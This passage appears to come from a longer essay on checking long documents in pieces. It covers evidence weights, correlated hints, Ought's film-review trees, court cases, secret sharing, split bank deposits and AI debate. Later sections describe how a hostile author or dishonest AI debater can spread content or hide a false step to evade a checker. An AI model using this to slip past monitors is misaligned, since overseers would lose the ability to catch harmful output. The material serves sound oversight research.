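An obvious fix is for each reader to add up the weights of evidence in its chunk and send the total, which is one short number however many hints the chunk contains. A hint's *weight of evidence* is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, so weights add where ratios multiply. In *decibans*, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm, a ratio of 1.3 is 1.14. Twenty such hints add up to 22.8. Starting odds of 1 to 100 are −20, so the total is +2.8, or odds of 1.9 to 1.

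Each reader has to report the right number, though. A reader who starts with odds of 1 to 100 and reports their own conclusion will put the chance of forgery at 1.3%. If twenty readers do this and the combiner averages their answers, the result is still 1.3%.

A probability also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, point out that one head in two tosses and twenty in forty both suggest a fair coin, but the next toss should change the first estimate far more. They gave nine models the results of 64 tosses, either as a full record or as a count of heads and tails, and measured how far new tosses moved the estimate. Depending on the model, the 64 tosses had the same weight as 20 to 53 new ones when given as a record, and 9 to 151 when given as a count. When the counts were first written out in a reasoning step, the range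 was 58 to 67 for both forms. A combiner should therefore do the sum explicitly instead of forming an impression from the reports.

Readers must also report the hints they looked for and didn't find. If a hint appears in 39% of forged logs and 30% of honest ones, its absence has a ratio of 0.61 / 0.70, or 0.87. If the readers check for 60 such hints and find 20, the 40 absences multiply to about 0.004. Combined with the 190 from the hints they found, this gives a total of 0.77, slightly in favour of honesty. Long documents contain many small oddities, so a list of twenty means little unless the combiner knows how many things the readers checked.

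Language models are not yet good at deciding how much weight to give each piece of evidence. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models a biological hypothesis, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in certain cancer cells. They then revealed up to 16 results from related experiments, and after each one the model estimated the probability that the hypothesis was true. Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rated the true one higher about three times in four. But their probabilities were no more accurate overall than answering 50% every time.

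Every model also tended to update too much on single results. On the logarithmic scale, the updates of one small untrained model were about eight times too large. These errors add up when the evidence is combined. If each reader doubles every weight, the ratios of 1.3 become 1.69, and the twenty hints multiply to 36,000 instead of 190. The combiner then gets odds of 360 to 1 instead of about 2 to 1.

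Training nearly removed the overreaction in one version of that small model. That training used 32,000 examples with known answers in each of three fields, and an overseer looking for forged logs is unlikely to have similar data.

### Hints that are not independent

The figure of 190 also assumes that the hints are independent. In the depot report, a log with no crossings-out and a log with readings exactly on the hour might both come from one very tidy technician. If so, the second hint adds little evidence beyond the first.

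Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for this from older work on combining estimates. If *k* sources have normally distributed errors with correlation ρ, together they are worth only

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent sources. With ρ = 0.1, twenty sources are worth 6.9. The formula is only approximate for yes-or-no hints, but if we apply it to the log, the combined ratio falls from 190 to about 6 and the probability of forgery from 66% to about 6%. More hints of the same kind can't make up for this, because their total value never exceeds 1/ρ, or ten independent hints.

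The combiner can't work out from the weights how two hints are correlated, because whether they share a cause also depends on information in more than one chunk. The ten safety papers that rest on one untested assumption are an example.

When Shao and colleagues told models exactly how strong the dependence was, the best models accounted for it almost perfectly. Each model saw six reports about a hidden fact, three from each of two sources, and every report had a 65% chance of being right. At a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports from one source should count as much as 1.70 independent reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave them almost exactly that weight, while Claude Haiku 5.5 counted them as 2.6 independent reports.

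A common precaution is to tell the model to count each source once. Opus and Sol followed this instruction, and their answers got worse when the three reports were independent because they discarded real evidence. The instruction helped Haiku only when the dependence was strong.

Overseers rarely know the correlation, and where reports come from has little effect on some models' choices. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models conflicting reports and varied whether the reports came from independent observations. This shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.7's by 55 and GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. The cases had no single right answer, so these figures measure sensitivity to independence, not accuracy.

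Two facts can also be much stronger evidence together than their separate ratios suggest. Suppose the thermometer's battery is flat by morning after 10% of honest nights and 13% of forged ones, a ratio of 1.3. Suppose also that forgers always fill in every hour of the log, while honest technicians do so on 77% of nights, so a log with no gaps also has a ratio of about 1.3. But an honest technician whose battery died overnight would usually have gaps in the log. If only 1% of honest nights have both a flat battery and a full log, against 13% of forged nights, the two facts together have a ratio of 13. Readers who each see one fact would each send 1.3, and the combiner would multiply them to get 1.69.

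The repair therefore needs someone to see the facts, or at least a description of them. *WildTrace* (2026), a test on long documents, reflects this in its scoring by giving a model full credit only if it finds the right passages and preserves the relation between them that answers the question.

Finally, a likelihood ratio compares two definite claims. Readings exactly on the hour favour forgery if the alternative is that an ordinary technician took them, but not if the alternative is that an automatic recorder did. If one reader takes "forged" to mean that someone invented the whole log and another that someone filled in one missing hour, their ratios can't be combined. A reader who knows only that something may be wrong can't assign a ratio, because they have no definite claim to weigh the evidence against.

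### Ought's film reviews

In 2020, Ought published the most direct test of judging an argument in pieces. In each trial, an expert read a randomly chosen film review and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true, or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then made the best case for the claim, even if it was false. A second expert chose quotations that undermined the case.

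These arguments came in three depths. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. One judge might see a subclaim and its quotations, while another saw the main claim and estimated how likely it was if all the subclaims were true. No judge saw the review or the rest of the argument.

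Ought combined the results using a *weakest-link rule*, under which a claim counts as true only if every step in its tree looks valid. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted the step if the judgment at a chosen percentile, such as the 25th, was above a threshold. A low percentile gives more weight to the most sceptical judges.

The analysis covered 2,722 judgments and 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that were accepted, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right.

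| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depth 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Depth 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Depth 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

(The first two rows include two extra trees that lacked enough judgments at depth 2.)

These figures overstate the method's performance because Ought chose the percentile and threshold after seeing the data, separately for each depth, to get the highest recall with precision above 0.80. Other settings did much worse. At depth 2, the median judgment with a threshold of 75% gave a precision of 0.60, a recall of 0.25 and an accuracy of 0.55, while rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51. The settings mattered so much because the judges disagreed widely about the same steps. Ought also says the results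 don't show whether depth 2 is better than depth 1, and in the table the two differ by only one accepted claim of each kind.

One mistake involved the false claim that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations, from Ebert's review, called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". Ebert meant immature adults, as the rest of the review makes fairly clear, for example by mentioning that one is a college graduate. But the second expert could quote only 200 characters in rebuttal, and the evidence was scattered.

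Ought describes cases where the claim looks more than 60% likely given the quotation but less than 10% likely given the whole review. In odds, the claim falls from more than 1.5 to 1 to less than 1 to 9, so the rest of the review has a combined likelihood ratio of more than 13 to 1 against it, and no short extract conveys that combined evidence.

The opposite mistake was to reject true claims because their support was spread too thinly. One example is Ebert's paragraph about a film, mentioned earlier. It describes a decent woman named Ruth, who puts up with a racist at the nursing home where she works, a man whose truck belches smoke in a traffic jam, and a stranger in a bar who spoils the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole shows that Ebert likes the film, but no single sentence does. Anyone who tries to prove it with short quotations will produce weak steps, and under the weakest-link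 rule one weak step is enough to reject the claim.

Ought proposed several remedies:

- let the second expert rebut with explanations as well as quotations, since no quotation can show that evidence is missing
- make each step simpler, which requires larger trees
- use deeper trees when the evidence is indirect
- have several people check that each claim is clearly true or false
- give judges more training and feedback

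It had not yet tried any of these. Larger trees also make the weakest-link rule more likely to reject true claims. If judges wrongly reject one good step in ten, a true claim with four steps survives 66% of the time, but one with twenty steps survives only 12% of the time. The judges would have to become more reliable as the trees grew.

The experiment had other weaknesses. The experts were Ought employees who knew its purpose, and they chose claims that suited depth-2 trees. Some depth-2 judges saw more text than depth-1 judges, and some people judged several steps of the same tree.

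### When one bad step is enough

The weakest-link rule suits mathematical proofs much better, because a proof fails if any necessary step fails. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite each proof as a set of self-contained blocks, each with its premises, conclusion and reasoning. The model then checked each block separately, and a final step picked out the serious objections. In one proof, an early result showed that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later step used this result as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The mistake was easy to spot because the rewritten block put the early result next to the step that misused it.

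This method found 66% of the 24 errors that mathematicians had identified in 16 research-level proofs, compared with 54% when the model judged each whole proof at once. False alarms were about equally common. The gap is only about three errors, but the method also did better on 100 published papers with known mistakes. These results are evidence that someone who judges an argument as a whole can miss a weak step.

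On competition problems, checking the original steps in isolation did worse than the full method, so splitting alone didn't produce the gain. The chunk readers still depend on a model that reads the whole document, because the rewriting model has to read the entire proof to work out which premises each block needs.

Missing steps are harder to spot than bad ones. In one setting of Ought's experiment, nine false claims passed, and in eight of those cases the judges hadn't noticed that key evidence was missing. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) found a similar problem in four small models that judged solutions to word problems. They accepted 78% to 99% of the solutions in which Madiraju had deleted a required step. The largest model flagged 29% of the solutions with an invented fact but only 5% of those with a missing step. Madiraju asked the models only whether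 the answer followed, so accepting a gap that a reader can easily fill is defensible. Stronger models might also do better.

### Divide and conquer in court

Courts have argued about the same problem. In 1998, a border agent in Arizona stopped a minivan on a remote dirt road and found more than 100 pounds of marijuana. The driver, Ralph Arvizu, argued that the agent had no good reason to stop him. An appeals court considered ten facts in turn and gave seven little or no weight. For example, it largely dismissed Arvizu's braking because drivers often slow down when they see the police, and his children's strange, mechanical waving because children often behave oddly. It then found that the other three facts did not justify the stop.

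In *United States v. Arvizu* (2002), the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed the lower court's ruling. The justices objected to rejecting factors "in isolation from each other" and wrote that an earlier case, *Terry v. Ohio*, "precludes this sort of divide-and-conquer analysis". In *Terry*, an officer had watched some men walk back and forth, look into a shop window and confer. Each act was "perhaps innocent in itself", but together they "warranted further investigation".

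The appeals court made the same mistake as the chunk readers who report only strong evidence. If each of the seven facts had a ratio of 1.3 and they were independent, giving them no weight would make the case about six times weaker. The Supreme Court also noted that a fact's weight depends on its setting, since slowing down means little on a busy San Francisco highway and more on an empty desert road.

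The appeals court had a serious reason for its method, however. It thought weighing everything together brought "a troubling degree of uncertainty and unpredictability" into the law. If someone says only that the facts look suspicious as a whole, nobody can tell whether they have counted one fact twice or relied on one that deserves no weight.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson raised a related objection in her dissent from the Supreme Court's *District of Columbia v. R.W.* (2026). Two people had run from a car at two in the morning as a police officer arrived, and the driver had started to reverse with a door still open. A lower court left out the radio call that had sent the officer there and the passengers' flight, then found too little suspicion in the rest. The majority reversed, repeating that "the whole is often greater than the sum of its parts". Jackson replied, "Announcing a conclusion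 without providing reasoning along the way is not helpful." She argued that any readable analysis has to go through the factors one at a time, and that the majority had done so too.

These cases are weak evidence that judging the whole picture is accurate. Arvizu was in court because the agent found drugs, and drivers whom the police stop for equally vague reasons and then release have no evidence to exclude. The legal standard is also low, because reasonable suspicion justifies only a brief stop and doesn't have to rule out innocent explanations. In a long document, a similar standard would justify re-reading the passages about the log, but not accusing Ms Okafor of forging it.

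Jackson's demand for reasons is compatible with adding up weak evidence, as long as nobody drops the small factors before adding them up. A model that has read the whole depot report could list every hint, give each a weight, and note which hints share a cause or strengthen each other. A person could then challenge any entry and see how much it matters. With twenty independent hints, removing one lowers the odds from 1.9:1 to about 1.5:1, while finding that they all depend on one tidy technician could remove most of the case.

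## Content deliberately spread across pieces

If somebody forged the depot's temperature log, they carelessly left four hints. A forger who knew how people would check the report might have left none that a reader who saw only one chunk would mention. Nearly all the documents in the experiments so far came from authors who weren't trying to make every piece look harmless, and people disagree about what the results show when an author is.

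Let *r*(*x*) be the chance that a checking system judges document *x* correctly. The system's *average-case reliability* is the mean of *r*(*x*) over some collection of documents. Its *worst-case reliability* is the lowest *r*(*x*) for any document an author could write. In the earlier example, a reader finds 95 of 100 planted contradictions. Suppose the five it misses all involve units, such as pounds on one page and kilograms on another. The reader misses one contradiction in twenty with ordinary authors, but it may miss every one planted by an author who knows about this weakness and wants to hide them.

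A checker's worst-case score can't be higher than its average score. A low score on ordinary documents therefore suggests that it will also do poorly on hostile ones, but a high score is little evidence that it will do well on them. Most real authors fall between the average and the worst case, because they don't know exactly how the checker works and their document still has to serve its purpose. Ought's film-review test came closest to hostile conditions, because experts argued for false claims as well as they could.

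### Secret sharing

Cryptography provides the extreme case. In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) divides a secret into *n* pieces so that any *k* of them reveal it and any *k* − 1 leave every possible value equally likely. One use is a company's cheque-signing device that needs the cards of any three executives, so a dishonest executive would need two accomplices.

The simplest example splits a secret into three shares, all of which are needed to recover it. The secret and each share are single bits. The secret is 1 if the number of ones among the shares is odd, and 0 if it is even. Coin tosses set the first two shares, and the third is chosen so that the three together give the secret.

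| Secret | Possible shares, all equally likely |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 000, 011, 101, 110 |
| 1 | 001, 010, 100, 111 |

With any one of the three digits hidden, both rows contain 00, 01, 10 and 11 exactly once. Someone who holds two shares therefore learns nothing about the secret from them. There is no weak evidence to add up either, because each share and each pair of shares has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

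A combiner who holds all three shares only has to count the ones, as with the alarm button, where one bit from each reader was enough. So a property can be completely invisible in every piece and every pair of pieces, yet easy to recover from very short reports. As with the cabinet, though, the readers have to know that the bit matters.

For other thresholds, Shamir uses geometry. If any two shares should be enough to recover the secret, he draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the height of the secret and gives each person a different point on it. Two points determine the line, but a single point is compatible with every possible height. Larger thresholds need curves instead of lines.

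A passage in a report differs from a random bit because it has to make sense in context and usually reveals something about its purpose. Real documents should therefore be easier to check than this limiting case, though nobody can say in general how much easier.

### Split bank deposits

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). Someone who wants to avoid a report can divide a large sum into smaller deposits, each of which would be legal and unremarkable on its own. This is called *structuring*. Requests to an AI system can likewise look harmless one at a time but add up to harmful use.

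Congress made the pattern itself a crime in 1986. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* punishes it with up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. The definition covers cash transactions of any amount, at one or more banks, on one or more days, if their purpose is to evade the report. A fixed rule, such as a ban on three deposits of over $9,000 in one week, would have given people another limit to stay under.

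Because the offence depends on purpose, the deposits alone rarely prove it. The FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the US bank examiners' manual, gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 in cash on Monday and again on Wednesday. The bank shouldn't assume structuring, and may need to check the account's history and what it knows about the customer. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court also required proof that the defendant, a gambler with a $160,000 casino debt, knew structuring was illegal. Congress responded by removing the word the Court had relied on, as the Department of Justice's *Sample Instruction* explains.

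Detecting structuring, which means splitting up cash transactions to avoid a report, depends on records that link the transactions. According to the FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a bank must add up a day's cash transactions across all its branches if it knows they are for the same person. It doesn't have to add up deposits made on different days for its currency transaction report, but FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit, notes that these can still be structuring. A bank that suspects structuring must file a separate suspicious activity report.

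No bank can see its customers' accounts at other banks. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems*, a joint project with the Bank of England, measured how much a view across banks would help detect money laundering in general. It simulated 1.8 million accounts at eight banks, with 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types. Each bank had detailed data on its own customers, while the payment system had only basic data, but on transfers between all the banks. Each detection method flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts.

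| Who looked | Illicit accounts found | Schemes of types absent from training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banks separately | 44% | 33% |
| Payment system alone | 39% | 31% |
| Banks using the payment system's warnings | 49% | 41% |

The wider view alone did worse than the separate banks because it lacked their detailed knowledge. It helped most with complex schemes involving many accounts at different banks. An earlier simulation, the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora*, reported larger gains, detecting up to three times as much complex laundering with up to 80% fewer false alarms.

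When the payment system's model had no past cases to learn from and searched only for unusual patterns, much like a checker asked whether anything looks wrong, it found 6% of the illicit accounts instead of 39%, and over 90% of its alerts were false. Learning from past cases helped even with types of scheme that those cases didn't include. But the simulated launderers followed fixed patterns and never adapted to the detector, so these results are closer to average-case than worst-case evidence.

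### Obfuscated arguments

An argument's length can also hide a flaw in it. This is a problem for debate between AI systems, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed in the hope that an opponent would point out the false step in any argument for a false answer. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that in tests with human debaters, a dishonest debater could often produce a long argument whose conclusion both sides knew was wrong, though neither knew which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

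Barnes and Christiano's simplest example uses a number so large that nobody can find its factors, although a quick test proves that it has some. The dishonest debater argues that it has none by claiming that no prime factor is below *X* and that none is above *X*. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which could also find the factors. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would make a real debate fail, because the honest side could explain why the error is hard to find. They had more trouble with physics questions, where the dishonest arguments looked much like the honest ones.

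The judge can hardly tell the two situations apart. In both, one debater says that the long argument is probably sound, and the other says that it probably contains a mistake somewhere. Every step the judge checks is correct if the argument is honest, and almost every step is correct if it is dishonest. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 50 at random has a 5% chance of finding it. Honest arguments can also be long. Two that the team wrote out had around 30 steps each with less than half of the tree complete, and judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest side.

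Unlike a secret share, the false step is wrong on its own, so in principle someone could find it without seeing the rest. The difficulty is how much work the search takes. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search, or robust enough that a wrong conclusion would require many false steps. They thought this limited iterated amplification as well as debate.

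### Replies from 2025 and 2026

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) removes the need to locate the flaw. The first debater splits the claim into subclaims, and the second only estimates how likely each is to be true. In the example with the factors, the second debater could give each step a probability of 50%. To defend the argument, the first would have to show that an estimate is too low, which is impossible without knowing more about the factors than the second does. The method works only if small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion, and its guarantee holds on average over many questions.

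*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a worst-case guarantee for the same class of problems. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and the first debater, Alice, says they do. If she says 66 support it and the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of them, so checking one of the 66 at random exposes her about a quarter of the time. If she says 50 support it, she may be wrong about only one, and a random check finds that error only one time in 50. The second debater, Bob, may therefore object that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if he is right, Alice loses immediately.

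The measure of sensitivity, ρ, is the solution to a small optimization problem. Give each subclaim *i* a weight *t*ᵢ of at least zero, and make

*t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₙ as small as possible,

on the condition that every group of subclaims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum is ρ. If Bob picks subclaims in proportion to their weights, he hits a false one with a probability of at least 1/ρ whenever the conclusion is wrong. Here ρ is about 4 when Alice claims 66 papers and 50 when she claims 50. For an argument with *n* steps that are all necessary, it is *n*.

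In a tree with *d* levels, one run of the debate has at least a 1/ρ*ᵈ* chance of exposing a false claim. With a sensitivity ρ of 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 300 runs give a 99% chance. Checking the whole tree would mean judging 99³, or about 970,000, statements. The guarantee holds for every question and every strategy Alice might use. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if its only access to human judgment is through verdicts on individual statements.

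This result is awkward for someone checking a long document. A claim that pages 3 and 90 contradict each other has a sensitivity of 1, because one check settles it. The claim that nothing is wrong with the report has an enormous sensitivity, because it is true only if every passage and every combination of passages is fine. Alice would lose defending that claim even if she were right, unless she found an argument for it with lower sensitivity.

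The theory also assumes that correct answers to the subclaims guarantee a correct answer overall. Content spread across pieces violates this assumption, since each chunk of a harmful document can be harmless on its own. The judge has to reject that way of splitting the question, and nothing in the protocol helps the judge notice what the split leaves out. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises a related worry, that debaters who are honest and follow the rules may still disclose information they shouldn't.

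### What each approach offers a defender

Judging the parts separately gives the weakest protection when the combiner receives only the verdicts. The remedy is to give the combiner the parts themselves and have it judge the assembled result, for example by running a finished program in a test environment. The parts often can't do anything until somebody puts them together, so assembly is a natural point to check. Barnes and Christiano apply this to debates by adding a question to every round about which answer is better given everything both sides have said. This lets the honest side attack a set of true statements that gives a false impression. However, the remedy requires evaluating the whole, which splitting was supposed to avoid. A test run also covers only the conditions that someone thought to test, and a prose report can't be run at all.

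Running notes can serve as linked records, like a bank's, if each entry stays word for word under the person, account or object it concerns, so no later reader can drop it while tidying up. Such records grow with the document, collect a lot of information about innocent people, and connect only entries that share a heading.

Re-reading helps most when the author can't predict how the chunks of a document will be grouped. Suppose a document has 200 chunks, and in each round a program randomly divides them equally among ten readers. Any two given chunks reach the same reader in about 9.5% of rounds, so the probability that this happens at least once in 30 rounds is 95%. This worst-case guarantee holds wherever the author put the two passages, as long as the chunks are assigned after the document is written. However, a reader who receives both passages may still overlook the connection. The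 method requires 30 readings of the whole document, or about 340 to have the same probability of bringing together three passages that matter only in combination.

A reader that takes in the whole document sees every combination of parts in one reading, but still has to recognize which parts belong together. It also can't see parts placed in a different document. How well such a reader detects content that a hostile author has spread out to avoid detection has largely not been measured. Measuring this would require testers to write documents meant to evade a particular reader, revise the ones it caught, and count how many eventually evaded it. None of the long-document experiments described above did this.
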